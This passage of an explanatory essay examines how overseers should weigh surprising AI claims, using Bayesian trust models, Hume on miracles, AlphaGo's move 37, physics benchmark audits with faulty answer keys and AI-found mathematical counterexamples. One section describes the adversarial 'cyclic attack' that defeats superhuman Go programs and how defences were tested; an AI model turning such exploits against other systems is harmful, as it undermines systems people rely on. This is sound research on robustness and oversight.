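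Whether distrust is reasonable also depends on how accurate the overseer's past estimates have been, because the 1 percent is her own estimate. If one in ten of the claims she rates at 1 percent turns out to be true, she should start from 10 percent, and a likelihood ratio of 4 then raises the probability to 31 percent.

Several weak arguments can add up to a strong one. Four arguments with a likelihood ratio of 4 each would raise the probability of a claim from 1 percent to 72 percent if they were independent. Arguments from the same system seldom are, because a mistake in one usually makes mistakes in the others more likely.

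Psychologists have used the same mathematics to study everyday arguments. *The rationality of informal argumentation* (Hahn and Oaksford, 2007) proposed it to explain why arguments of the same form can differ in strength. *Rational argument, rational inference*, a later review, compares two arguments that rest on a lack of evidence: that ghosts must exist because nobody has disproved them, and that a book must be in the library because the catalogue doesn't list it as borrowed. A catalogue would usually show a loan, so the missing record is good evidence that the book is there. Nobody could prove that ghosts don't exist even if they don't, so the lack of a proof is poor evidence that they do. The review also points out that "God exists, because God exists" is valid but gives no one a reason to change their mind, so validity alone doesn't make an argument worth accepting.

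In one of its experiments, 73 people rated how convincing such arguments were, and both the reliability of the source and their own prior belief affected the ratings, as Bayes' rule requires. Some psychologists go further and argue that people make many apparent mistakes in logic experiments because they treat the problems as questions about probability. That might excuse some of the Plymouth students, but they were told to assume the premises were true, and a person who does that has no reason to doubt what follows from them.

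### Hume on miracles

David Hume made the best-known philosophical case for distrusting surprising reports in his essay on miracles, part of *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748). He argued that we should believe someone who reports a miracle only if it would be more miraculous for them to be wrong, and that no report of a miracle had ever met this standard.

A common modern reading of Hume compares the chance that a claim is true and the system argues for it convincingly with the chance that it is false and the system argues for it convincingly. Suppose a claim has a 1 percent chance of being true before the system argues for it, and the system argues convincingly for 80 percent of true claims. The first chance is then 0.8 percent. If the system also argues convincingly for 20 percent of false claims, the second chance is 19.8 percent, and Hume would reject the claim. If it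 does so for only 0.2 percent of false claims, the second chance falls to about 0.2 percent, and Hume would accept the claim.

Hume also proposed a broader principle, quoted in Langtry's *Hume on Testimony to the Miraculous*, that testimony loses force "in proportion as the fact is more or less unusual". Taken literally, this is too strong. Suppose a friend draws a card from a shuffled pack and says it is the seven of clubs. The chance of drawing that card was one in 52. If your friend misreads one card in 20 and then names one of the other cards at random, you should still be 95 percent sure it is the seven of clubs, because a mistake would most likely have produced some other name. Now suppose your friend wins a bet if the card is the ace of spades, and falsely claims to have it one time in 20 when the card is something else. If your friend announces the ace, you should be only 28 percent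 sure.

Both cards were equally improbable, but a false report of the ace was much more likely. Similarly, an overseer who asks for the result of a long calculation and gets 48,317 has no reason to doubt it just because she would have thought that exact number very unlikely beforehand. She has more reason to doubt an answer that a faulty system would be likely to give, for instance because its training rewarded answers of that kind.

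### How sure is sure enough

Hume's comparison accepts any claim that is more likely true than false. That is the right rule only if the two kinds of error are equally costly. In general, an overseer who wants to keep the expected cost as low as possible should accept when

P(true) > cost of false acceptance / (cost of false acceptance + cost of false rejection)

If accepting a false claim is nine times as bad as rejecting a true one, the overseer should accept a claim only when she is more than 90 percent confident that it is true, so she should reject even the claim that reached 80 percent.

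By contrast, if the city would close the road link for a one-month trial, wrongly rejecting the answer would do more harm than wrongly accepting it. If the survey is out of date, as in the earlier example, drivers lose 15 minutes a trip for a month. If the answer is right and the city rejects it, they lose the same 15 minutes for as long as the link stays open, say ten years. The second loss is 120 times the first, so the threshold is 1/121, or about 0.8 percent. Even if the contractor had given the closure only a 1 percent chance of working, she should have approved the trial (ignoring the cost of running it and any better ideas it would delay). If the city planned to remove the link permanently, either mistake would last ten years, and the threshold would rise to 50 percent.

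Combining this rule with Bayes' rule shows how good an argument has to be:

likelihood ratio needed = (cost of false acceptance / cost of false rejection) × (P(false) / P(true))

If false acceptance and false rejection are equally bad, a claim with a prior probability of 50 percent needs a likelihood ratio of only 1, while a claim at 1 percent needs 99. If false acceptance is nine times as bad, the required ratios are 9 and 891. It is therefore reasonable to require stronger evidence for surprising conclusions when the question is whether they are true, and the formula shows how much stronger. People who would give up some of an AI system's performance for safety are in effect treating false acceptance as much worse than false rejection.

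### When surprise lowers trust in the source

So far the overseer has known how reliable the system is. Usually she has to work that out as well, and the claims themselves affect her opinion. Bovens and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, model a source that is either fully reliable or no better than a randomizer. A reliable source reports the truth. A randomizer makes the report with some fixed probability *a*, whether it is true or not. In the simplest version, if the overseer thinks a claim has probability *h* and trusts the source with probability *r*, then after hearing the claim her trust becomes

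new r = h × r / [h × r + a × (1 − r)]

The overseer's trust falls whenever *h*, the probability she gives the claim, is smaller than *a*, the probability that a randomizer would make it. For a yes-or-no question, *a* might be one half, so any claim she considers unlikely lowers her trust.

Suppose a system is reliable, and an overseer starts out 90 percent sure that it is. The system makes three true claims on unrelated subjects, each of which she gave a 10 percent chance beforehand.

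| | Her belief in the new claim | Her trust if she never learns the outcomes | Her trust if she learns each claim was true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any claim | – | 90% | 90% |
| After the first | 68% | 64% | 95% |
| After the second | 34% | 26% | 97% |
| After the third | 16% | 7% | 99% |

With a threshold of 50 percent, she would accept the first claim and reject the other two, although the system was right every time. She applies Bayes' rule correctly. If claims like these were true only one time in ten, a system that made three in a row would probably be a randomizer. But her estimate of 10 percent is too low for a system that knows things she doesn't. If she acts only on the claims she accepts, she may never see the results that would lead her to raise it.

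Hahn and colleagues distinguish *outcome-based* updating, in which people judge a source by whether its claims turn out to be true, from *expectation-based* updating, in which they judge it by how well its claims fit what they already believe. For example, hearing someone say that the Earth is flat lowers most people's opinion of the speaker. The developer of a pregnancy test can judge it by outcomes, because it eventually becomes clear who was pregnant, but a jury has to judge a witness without finding out whether the testimony was true.

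Simulations suggest that trusting a source less because its claims are surprising is a poor way to judge its reliability. *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn, 2019) describes earlier simulations in which isolated agents each received ten pieces of evidence. Some agents adjusted their trust according to how well the evidence matched their expectations, while others assumed throughout that the evidence was right 66 percent of the time. The two groups were about equally accurate, and the adjusters did slightly worse when the evidence was good. Adjusting trust helped somewhat when agents started with accurate background knowledge, but an overseer lacks that knowledge when a system's abilities exceed hers. In larger simulations by Hahn and colleagues, adjusting trust this way also left some groups with members who were almost certain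 of opposite answers, even though every agent was trying only to be accurate.

People judge a source's reliability partly by whether its claims are expected. In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) asked 131 people to rate a speaker's reliability from 0 to 10, before and after learning what the speaker had claimed. For example, one speaker recommended either plenty to drink or valium for a severe cough. Unexpected claims lowered the ratings by about 1.1 points, and expected ones raised them by about half a point. In a repeat with 79 online workers, expected claims again raised the ratings, but the drop after unexpected ones was too small to be conclusive. In two companion experiments, people who heard a claim from a disreputable source believed it less than before, by 0.7 and 1.7 points. An overseer who reacted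 this way to an AI system would treat its surprising answers as evidence for the opposite.

Hedging an unlikely claim may not protect the speaker's reputation. In *We might be wrong, but we think that hedging doesn't protect your reputation*, Collins and Hahn (2019) ran six experiments on phrases such as "I suspect that" and "I might be wrong, but I think", and found no clear evidence that they protected people who made unlikely claims. All the speakers were people, and readers may react differently to an AI system.

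### Ways to check the source

Bovens and Hartmann list calibration, or testing against a more reliable instrument, as one way to get good evidence from a doubtful one. An overseer can similarly test an AI system with questions whose answers she can look up. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, each correct answer to a yes-or-no question doubles the odds that the source is reliable, so five in a row would raise her confidence in the system's reliability from 7 percent to 70 percent. Some of the questions should have surprising answers, since a system that only repeated common opinion would otherwise pass. Even then, good results under one set of conditions may not carry over to another, as the pneumonia records show.

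She can also ask a second, independent source. Bovens and Hartmann's chapter *Testimony* (2003) discusses "too odd not to be true" reasoning, in which agreement between independent witnesses can make an implausible report more credible than a plausible one. Suppose each source has a 50 percent chance of being reliable and otherwise guesses at random. If a question has two equally likely answers, one source's answer is 75 percent likely to be right, and an answer both sources give is 90 percent likely to be right. If there are 100 equally likely answers, one source's answer is only about 50 percent likely to be right, but an answer both give is 99 percent likely to be right, because two guessers would rarely pick the same one.

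Asking the same source twice is sometimes better than asking two different sources. Bovens and Hartmann show that this happens when the source is probably unreliable and random guessing would seldom produce the report, since a repeated report then suggests that the source isn't guessing. But in their model, an unreliable source guesses afresh each time. An AI system with a fault in its training may give the same wrong answer every time, and so may a second system trained on the same data.

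## What do unexpected moves by game-playing programs show?

An overseer who rejects a surprising answer often never finds out whether it was right. In a game, the program plays its move even if the experts watching think it is a mistake, and their judgment can then be compared with the result. The best-known example comes from March 2016, when AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, four games to one.

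### Move 37

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. They try to surround territory and capture stones by surrounding them completely. Early in the second game, Lee placed a white stone on the fourth line from the right-hand edge. With move 37, AlphaGo placed a black stone diagonally next to it, on the fifth line.

Players call this a shoulder hit. It presses the opponent's stone towards the edge, which gives the opponent territory there and the attacker influence in the centre. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising results from AI research, quotes David Silver of the AlphaGo team, who recalled that players learn from a young age to make this move only on the third or fourth line. On the fifth, it risks giving the opponent a strip four lines deep, and two-thirds of the points on the board lie within four lines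 of an edge.

*Stonefight at the Goke Corral*, a blog post written before the third game, reports that Michael Redmond, a top-ranked professional commentating in English, at first thought someone had transmitted the wrong move. The post also gives its writer's first impression, that a beginner might have played it. Lee spent more than 15 of his remaining 95 minutes on his reply.

The next day, Redmond told the American Go E-Journal that the move "really took me by surprise", and that one of the programmers had found a figure of about one in ten thousand for it. Google explained after the match that this was the estimated chance of a human playing the move, though people have since interpreted it in several ways. It doesn't measure the chance of winning. The estimate came from a network that DeepMind had trained on games between strong amateurs, so strictly speaking it predicted how they would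 play, not how professionals like Lee would. A recent network from KataGo, a stronger program that learned by playing itself, gives the same move a probability of about 25 percent before any search.

### Did it win the game?

Hassabis (2026), the head of DeepMind, wrote in *From games to biology and beyond* that the move "proved to be decisive" because the stone was in exactly the right place a hundred or so moves later. People who followed the game at the time were less sure. Redmond thought Lee had a good chance until the middle game and then played a few slack moves. Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016) quotes the Korean commentator Yoo Changhyuk, who blamed mistakes Lee made in overtime. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* concluded that the move was a psychological blow but did not win the game in analytical terms. Lee's own account fits Hassabis's view better. The American Go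 E-Journal's *AlphaGo Scores Another Win to Go Up 2-0 Against Lee Sedol* (2016) reported that he said after the game that he had never felt he was leading.

Later programs rate move 37 as good, but not as the only good move. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) analysed the game with KataGo, whose top choice was to make one other exchange first and then play the same move. KataGo rated other moves about equally well, and its estimated chance of winning barely changed around move 37. So the experts who thought the move was a blunder were wrong, but it probably didn't decide the game.

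### How AlphaGo came to play it

DeepMind first trained a network to predict what human players would do. It then had the program play against itself, with the result of the game as the only reward, and used those games to train a second network to estimate the chance of winning from any position. During a match, the program searches through possible continuations. In simplified form, it next examines whichever move has the highest value of

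Q + c × P / (1 + N)

Here Q is how well the move has done in the search so far, P is the estimated probability that a human would play it, N is the number of times the search has already examined it, and c is a constant. A move that humans would play 30 percent of the time starts with a bonus 3,000 times as large as that of a move they would play one time in ten thousand. But a move's bonus shrinks each time the search examines it, and after about 3,000 examinations of the likely move, the two bonuses are equal. If the program then tries the unlikely move and finds that it tends to lead to wins, the move's high Q makes the search examine it again.

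Human habits therefore influenced which moves AlphaGo examined first, but it kept or dropped them based on its estimates of who would win. Bailey (2017), in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, reasons that the second network must have learned the value of such moves from self-play, since the first would have counted against them. Bailey adds that the program could easily have missed the move, because both its training and its search involved chance.

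### A thought experiment: professionals score every move

Researchers often cite move 37 when they argue about how to train AI systems. This hypothetical example, with invented numbers, considers how a different reward would have affected that move. If DeepMind had hired a panel of professional players to score each move from 0 to 1 as the program played it, before anyone knew how the game would end, the program would have received an approval reward instead of an outcome reward.

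Suppose the panel scores move 37 at 0.3 and a conventional move at 0.7, while the true chances of winning are 55 percent with move 37 and 54 percent with the conventional move. If training uses only the panel's scores, the program becomes less likely to repeat move 37 each time it plays it. Eventually it stops playing the move, and the panel never sees the games that would have changed its mind.

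Mixing the two rewards would still remove good moves whose advantage is slight, even if the panel's approval had only a small weight. According to later analyses, move 37 was one of these moves. Suppose the program earns 1 point for a win, plus the panel's score multiplied by a weight *w*. Move 37 gains 0.01 points from the extra wins and loses 0.4*w* from the panel's disapproval, so the conventional move scores higher whenever *w* is above 0.025. If a surprising move drew the same disapproval but raised the chance of winning by 20 percentage points, the program would still choose it up to a weight of 0.5.

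The panel might have been more generous if its members could have played through the continuations AlphaGo had examined. Within a day Redmond called the game "exquisite", though by then he knew AlphaGo had won. A panel would have some advantages. It would give feedback on every move instead of once a game, which would help a weak program improve quickly. It would also rightly mark down most fifth-line shoulder hits by ordinary players, as well as AlphaGo's mistakes in the game it lost three days later.

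### When the strange moves were mistakes

In the fourth game, AlphaGo was ahead when Lee wedged a stone into the centre of the board with move 78. Google estimated that this move also had a one-in-ten-thousand chance of being played by a human. AlphaGo answered badly with move 79, when it estimated its chance of winning at 70 percent. That estimate fell sharply at move 87, and the program made a run of very poor moves before resigning. Its search had probably explored Lee's move very little because humans would so rarely play it. An AlphaGo researcher told the University of Toronto that it was hard to identify exactly which weakness had led to the loss.

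After the second game, the professional An Younggil suggested that a slack-looking move by AlphaGo might be a declaration of victory. This was reasonable, because the program maximised its chance of winning rather than its margin, so it would give up points to make a win safer. But a spectator who applied the same idea to the fourth game would have mistaken AlphaGo's collapse for a sign that it was winning. The fifth game was even harder to interpret. Google wrote that one early move seemed wrong but was possibly a good new idea, while Redmond compared it to the error in game four. AlphaGo won the game, but that doesn't show that the move was good.

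Researchers later found much worse errors in stronger programs. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an opponent trained specifically to exploit KataGo. The opponent gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounds the ring, and KataGo doesn't respond to the danger until it is too late to save the stones. This *cyclic attack* beat a 2022 version of KataGo in 97 percent of games, at a setting far above what it needs to outplay humans. One of the researchers learned the attack and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help. The defense is easy to explain to a novice.

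KataGo's developer added examples of the attack to the program's training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested this defence and two others by training new attackers against each (*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, 2024).

| Defence | Results for new attackers |
|---|---|
| Training on examples of the attack (KataGo's own method) | 92% wins for a retrained version of the original attacker; 91% for a new kind of attack; 56% against the May 2024 version, with far more search |
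| Nine rounds of training against ever newer attackers | 90% wins, using 26% of the computing power spent on the defended program; 81% for another attacker, using under 5% |
| Replacing the type of neural network | Cyclic attacks still worked |

The 91 percent came from a new trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit. Most of the other attacks were variants of the original, and people find them no harder to defend against. KataGo had learned to resist particular examples without learning the general point that a ring of stones can be captured. In a 2026 interview with Lantz in *go lives*, the Go teacher Nate Morse said that KataGo's developers were still asking for positions that it misjudges.

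A surprising move from a much stronger player is not proof of insight. An amateur watching KataGo lose a ring of stones would be right to call the play a blunder, even though KataGo would beat that amateur in almost any ordinary game.

The experts who objected to move 37 had a rule of thumb, but nobody produced a sequence of moves that punished it, whereas a player who knows the cyclic attack can produce such a sequence. Morse similarly distinguishes reading, which means working out what will happen move by move, from judging which of the resulting positions is better. He was discussing a 2026 match in which Shin Jinseo, the world's top player, beat KataGo by two games to one after starting with a two-stone handicap, worth about 18 points. In Morse's opinion, Shin read at least as well as the program in all three games, but KataGo was far better at judging positions. If that holds more generally,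 a strong human player's objection to a move should carry much more weight when the player can show how the move loses than when it only looks wrong.

Shin's one loss shows how an expert can misread a strange move. KataGo played an odd third move, and Shin thought the program was trying to exploit him instead of playing its best. He responded too defensively and then overcorrected.

### Poker and Diplomacy

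Dharna and colleagues describe similar surprises in other games. In 2017 the poker program Libratus beat top professionals partly by *overbetting*, or betting far more than the pot was worth, sometimes about $10,000 into a pot of $100 or $200. Noam Brown, who led its development, said many top players had ignored the tactic because they associated it with bad players. They were right about most people who overbet, but this association kept them from noticing that the tactic works with the right balance of hands.

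Diplodocus, a program for a version of the board game Diplomacy in which players can't talk to each other, played Germany as a naval power, which left its western border weak. As England, it once abandoned its whole homeland and later won it back. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player, adopted some of its ideas but still avoids its full German opening. He suspects that the opening would improve his average result, but he hates the thought of throwing away a game he would otherwise have done well in. His refusal isn't a false rejection, because he understands the strategy and prefers steadier results.

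These stories can't tell us how often a program's strange choices are good ones. People remember and collect the ones that worked.

### What people learned from the programs

After 2016, Go professionals could study strong programs at home, and their play changed. In a 2023 paper, Minkyu Shin, Jin Kim, Bas van Opheusden and Thomas Griffiths examined more than 5.8 million moves from professional games between 1950 and 2021. For each move, they used a superhuman program to compare the player's chance of winning after that move with the chance after the program's own choice. Professionals began making significantly better decisions once superhuman programs had appeared. They also played more moves that had not appeared in earlier games, and these new moves became better on average.

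Because a program did the grading, players who memorised the openings it rated highest would score higher, and some memorisation does happen. In the second game of his match, Shin Jinseo played a notoriously complicated corner sequence perfectly because he had memorised KataGo's answers. But Morse thinks the main lesson players took from the programs was that they can break off any standard sequence early if the position elsewhere on the board justifies it.

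In work first released in 2023, Lisa Schut and colleagues tried to directly teach people ideas from AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned chess entirely from self-play. They searched its network for patterns that influenced its choice of moves, then discarded those that already appeared in human games or that they couldn't teach to a weaker network. Four leading grandmasters tried to solve positions that illustrated the remaining patterns, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then attempted new positions of the same kind. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set.

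The result suggests that some of what looks alien in a program's play is merely unfamiliar, and that an expert can learn to recognise it from enough worked examples. But the study had four participants and no comparison group, so it is weak evidence about how much the lessons helped. The researchers had also removed the ideas that were hardest to teach, so the result doesn't show that people can learn every idea a stronger program uses.

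### Why games are a special case

Everyone in these examples could eventually compare their first impressions with an undisputed result. The rules of Go determine who has won, and Redmond's opinion of move 37 had no effect on the score. A program can also easily play millions of games against itself, and losing one harms nobody. It needs that many because one result is weak evidence about any single move, which is why people could still argue about move 37 after AlphaGo had won. A hospital deciding whether to send asthmatic pneumonia patients home can't try both choices on the same patient, and a mathematician reading a long proof has no final score to show whether it is correct.

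## Have experts marked correct AI answers in science and mathematics as wrong?

Experts have marked correct AI answers wrong many times, but mostly without reading them. To test an AI system on science questions, an expert usually writes down each answer in advance, and a program or another AI model compares the system's answers with this *answer key*. If the expert made a mistake in the key, the grader will reject every correct answer to that question, however good the argument for it. Cases where an expert read a correct AI argument and rejected it because of its conclusion are much harder to find. In the best-documented cases from mathematics, experts accepted an AI system's argument for the opposite of what they had expected.

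### An audit of physics tests

In 2026, AI systems were solving open problems in mathematics but scoring below 50 percent on some physics benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Physicists who used these systems at work thought they were better than their scores suggested. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), a team mostly at Yale, suspected that the benchmarks were flawed. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, they audited six benchmarks, three drawn largely from public exercises and exams and three written by experts specifically to test AI systems.

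They gave the questions from four of the six benchmarks to GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model, and collected the 250 questions on which the grader rejected every attempt. Physics PhD students then read each question, the answer key and the model's answer, and assigned each rejection one of three causes. A *model error* meant the question and key were sound and the model was wrong. A *grader error* meant the grader failed to recognise that the model's answer agreed with a correct key. A *benchmark error* meant the question or the key was flawed.

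| Benchmark | Rejections | Benchmark error | Grader error | Model error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| HLE-Physics | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |

PHYBench, PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics are the benchmarks from public sources. Of their 152 rejections, 148 were not the model's fault.

Most of the grader errors were formatting errors. One question asked for the tension in a rope tied around three balls of weight P. The model answered P/(3√6) and the key had √6P/18, which is the same number, but the grading program compared the two expressions piece by piece and gave the model zero. Other questions could not be answered. One asked for an electron's time of flight, with a choice of 330, 66 or 33 nanoseconds, but gave no distance or speed. The model replied that the time could not be determined, and the grader marked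 it wrong because the key had 33.

In these cases a program graded the answers by comparing expressions, so the 148 out of 152 doesn't measure how often physicists reject surprising answers.

GPT-5.6-Sol's score on HLE-Physics, the physics part of an expert-written test named Humanity's Last Exam, rose from 47.3 to 78.7 percent after the audit. This figure is easy to misread, because the set of questions changed. The auditors threw out the 86 faulty questions and scored the model again on the other 116. On the original 202 questions, 47.3 percent amounts to about 95 accepted answers. If all of those had been on the 116 good questions, the model's score on them would already have been 82 percent, so dropping the faulty questions could explain the whole rise. (The model did not simply fail those questions. Ansari and colleagues note that it often solved one correctly and disagreed with a wrong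 key.)

The audit's reviewers looked only at rejected answers, so they could not find false acceptances among the 252 accepted ones. They also saw a preliminary review written by an AI system, which may have biased them in the model's favour. Two reviewers judged 196 of the questions independently and agreed on 140. Most of their disagreements were about whether the grader or the benchmark was at fault, but 22 were about whether the model was wrong, and a third reviewer settled those.

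For the remaining two benchmarks, both written by experts, specialists reviewed the questions whether or not the model had failed them. They were asked to outline their own approach before reading any reference solution, which gives some protection against simply agreeing with it. They found faults in 30 of 50 questions on one benchmark and 21 of 56 on the other.

### When the expert's own answer was wrong

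Ansari and colleagues count wrong answer keys together with ambiguous questions and missing assumptions, so their totals don't show how often an expert got the physics or arithmetic wrong. Some of their examples are clear cases of such mistakes.

A question from HLE-Physics asks about the angles between four stars, as seen by two observers moving relative to each other. The answer is a ratio of two quantities of the form 1 − cos θ. A cosine is never more than 1, so the ratio cannot be negative, but the answer key gave −√2. The question's author had derived the right expression and then made an arithmetic error in the last line. The model's answer, 2 − √2, was correct.

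In a PHYBench question, two spacecraft travel at equal speeds through a drifting medium, and an outside observer measures their speeds as v₁ and v₂. The question asks for the medium's lowest possible drift speed. The answer key gives a complicated expression that always simplifies to zero. That can't be right when v₁ and v₂ differ, because the observer would measure the same speed for both craft if the medium were still.

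The UGPhysics example comes closest to an error of belief. It concerns a weight on a spring, slowed by drag. Students learn that one particular amount of drag, *critical damping*, brings the weight to rest soonest. The question asks whether the weight could ever return to its equilibrium position faster with less drag than that. The answer in the key is no, but the model answered yes. If someone pulls the weight aside and lets go, it swings through the equilibrium position when there is less drag, but under critical damping it only approaches that position and in theory never reaches it. The textbook rule is about settling without overshooting. The reviewer thought the question's author might have meant that, but the question doesn't specify it. A teacher who knew the rule well and was grading by hand could easily have marked the model's answer wrong.

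Answer keys written by leading specialists can also contain mistakes. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics from experts. Each has an answer that is hard to guess, and a typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. The best system, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, got 49 of the 50 right when it could search the web. Its score was lower at first because it had disagreed with the key on several other problems. When the organisers went back to the experts who had contributed those problems, the experts found subtle mistakes in their own solutions, and Astra's answers matched all the corrected versions.

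So when Astra and an expert disagreed, the expert was usually wrong. As systems improve, experts will be wrong in a larger share of disagreements, even if they make no more mistakes than before. Suppose an expert writes an answer key for 100 questions and gets 10 wrong. If a system gets two different questions wrong, it will disagree with the key on 12 questions and be right on 10 of them. If the system instead gets half the questions wrong, including half of those the expert got wrong, it will disagree with the key on up to 55 questions and be right on only five. A developer could reasonably trust the key when testing the weaker system, but most of the stronger system's apparent failures would be worth rechecking, which would take an expert perhaps a day for each.

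(Astra made false rejections of its own. Without web access it failed three more problems, and on two of them it declared that the problem had no solution.)

Official exam solutions contain mistakes too. In *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent*, Huang (2026) had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro check the problems and solutions of the 2025 International Physics Olympiad before using them as a test. The model found three errors, which Huang then confirmed. One was a miscalculated formula in an official solution. Another was a graph that showed radio signals shifted to higher frequencies when their source was moving away, although they should have shifted to lower ones.

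The remaining error affected the marking. Contestants had to read a point off a curve of orbital speeds in a galaxy and calculate the mass at its centre. Any point beyond the peak should have given the same mass, but the curve fell too steeply, so different points gave different masses. The marking scheme accepted answers within 25 percent of one value. A contestant who chose a point near the peak, read it accurately and used the right formula would have got an answer outside that range and lost the mark. The mark was worth a tenth of a point out of 30. Huang found no sign that anyone had publicly noticed the error before.

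### A conjecture that nearly everyone believed

Unlike an answer key, people can revise their judgments when they see a good argument, and they have recently had several occasions to do so in mathematics. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved the unit distance conjecture, which Paul Erdős proposed in 1946.

The question is how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart if you place *n* points on a flat surface. Points in a row give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős found that a suitably rescaled grid gives more, about n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs for some constant C. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, and he conjectured that this happens for every arrangement. The model found arrangements, for infinitely many values of n, with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. Will Sawin,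 a mathematician at Princeton, later showed that δ can be 0.014. A fixed δ eventually exceeds the shrinking term in Erdős's exponent, but only with far more points than anyone could draw, so nobody would have found these arrangements by sketching examples.

In *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, by Alon, Bloom and colleagues, nine mathematicians checked and simplified the proof and added personal comments. Timothy Gowers wrote that he had thought about the problem a little and that "it never occurred to me to try to disprove it". His reason was that the conjecture would imply a related one about the number of different distances among n points, which Larry Guth and Nets Katz had already proved almost completely, so it seemed likely that the unit distance conjecture would be true too. This was fair evidence, since a true consequence makes a claim more probable, but a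 false claim can also have true consequences.

When Gowers first heard about the result on a video call, he mistakenly thought the model had proved the conjecture. He spent the evening wondering whether mathematicians would soon be obsolete. He was relieved to learn the next morning that the model had disproved it, because he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky. He wrote that he would have recommended the paper without hesitation to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals.

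OpenAI asked Daniel Litt to check the proof because he knew the number theory it used. He wrote that he soon convinced himself it was correct.

These remarks are good evidence that the profession quickly accepted an unwelcome conclusion, but weaker evidence that individuals overcame their disbelief by following the argument, because the people best placed to check it mostly had no strong belief to overcome. Litt had little experience with the problem, and Arul Shankar and Melanie Matchett Wood, who also know the number theory, had never come across it. Gowers did have a strong belief, but he said he lacked the background to assess the proof in detail, so he was partly relying on colleagues. Noga Alon and Thomas Bloom are closer to being experts persuaded against their expectations, since both work in the area and accepted the result even though it surprised them.

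A developer could deliberately copy this arrangement. The steps of the proof required expertise in number theory, and the number theorist's lack of an opinion about points in the plane did no harm.

### Why people hadn't tried it

Sawin and Jacob Tsimerman explain how good mathematicians could come close to finding the construction and then give up. The points in Erdős's grid correspond to the numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. Many other number systems could take their place. The natural approach is to pick one and use more and more of its numbers, but Sawin calculated that this gives Erdős's result again, whichever system you pick. Nothing in the calculation suggests that the choice of system matters, so there is no apparent reason to try a sequence of them. OpenAI's model kept the limit on the size of the numbers fixed and moved through systems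 of ever higher *degree*, which roughly means that each number takes more and more coordinates to describe.

Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample. At a colleague's suggestion, he tried a varying family of number systems, but with a limit on their degree. He also thought of letting the degree grow, which he called "a very scary dynamic" that often fails, takes a lot of time and offers little intuition to guide you. He thinks AI systems may have an advantage here because they can keep pursuing such approaches without getting overwhelmed.

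According to Bloom, to find the counterexample a person would have needed serious time to spend on the problem, a willingness to look for a disproof although Erdős kept repeating that the conjecture was true, a hunch that the old construction was worth generalising, and a good knowledge of a distant branch of number theory. Wood believes the same nine experts would have found a counterexample if someone had assembled them a month earlier to look for one and they had spent as much time on it as they spent on the model's proof, but nobody had a particular reason to assemble them.

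### A counterexample that anyone can check

Two months later, on 19 July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture on social media. He had found it with the company's model Claude Fable 5.

Ott-Heinrich Keller posed the Jacobian conjecture in 1939. It concerns maps that move points in space according to polynomial formulas. The *Jacobian determinant* of such a map measures how much the map stretches or squeezes space near each point. If the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map never folds or crushes space locally. The conjecture was that another polynomial map can then always undo the first. Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* recounts a long history of claimed proofs, some by famous mathematicians, all of which turned out to contain subtle errors.

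Alpöge's map sends the point (x, y, z) to the point with these three coordinates:

(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

2x − 3x²y − x³z

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, which is tedious to confirm by hand but quick with algebra software. The rest of the check needs only school arithmetic. The map sends (0, 0, −1/4) to (−1/4, 0, 0). It sends (1, −3/2, 13/2) to the same point. There, 1 + xy is −1/2, so the first coordinate of the result is −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, and the other two are zero. The map also sends (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to that point. Since three points have the same image, the map has no inverse, and the conjecture is false in three dimensions. *On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) points out that adding coordinates that the map leaves unchanged makes the conjecture false in every higher dimension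 too. The two-dimensional case is still open.

This map looks very implausible. Terence Tao points out in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that it has to satisfy far more conditions than there are coefficients to adjust. Three polynomials of degree seven in three variables have 360 coefficients in total, while their Jacobian determinant, which can have degree 18, is constant only if 1,329 separate quantities are all zero. Someone judging by plausibility would have bet heavily against the map. But verification settled the matter, and Tao calls it extremely quick. Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'*, reports that mathematicians had verified the result by the next morning.

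They accepted it without understanding where it came from. Akhil Mathew, who had suggested the problem to Alpöge, told Roytburg that one can check that it's correct but "it would be nice to be able to tell a story". Arno van den Essen, who had worked on the conjecture since 1985, heard about the map within hours and was "pleasantly surprised". He then rebuilt it in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026), using only elementary mathematics and making the simplest choice at every stage. He started from the expression x + x²y, which he knew could not produce a counterexample in two dimensions. At first he thought it unlikely to be part of one in three dimensions, so he used a longer version, but the short one later turned out to work too.

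### Faster multiplication

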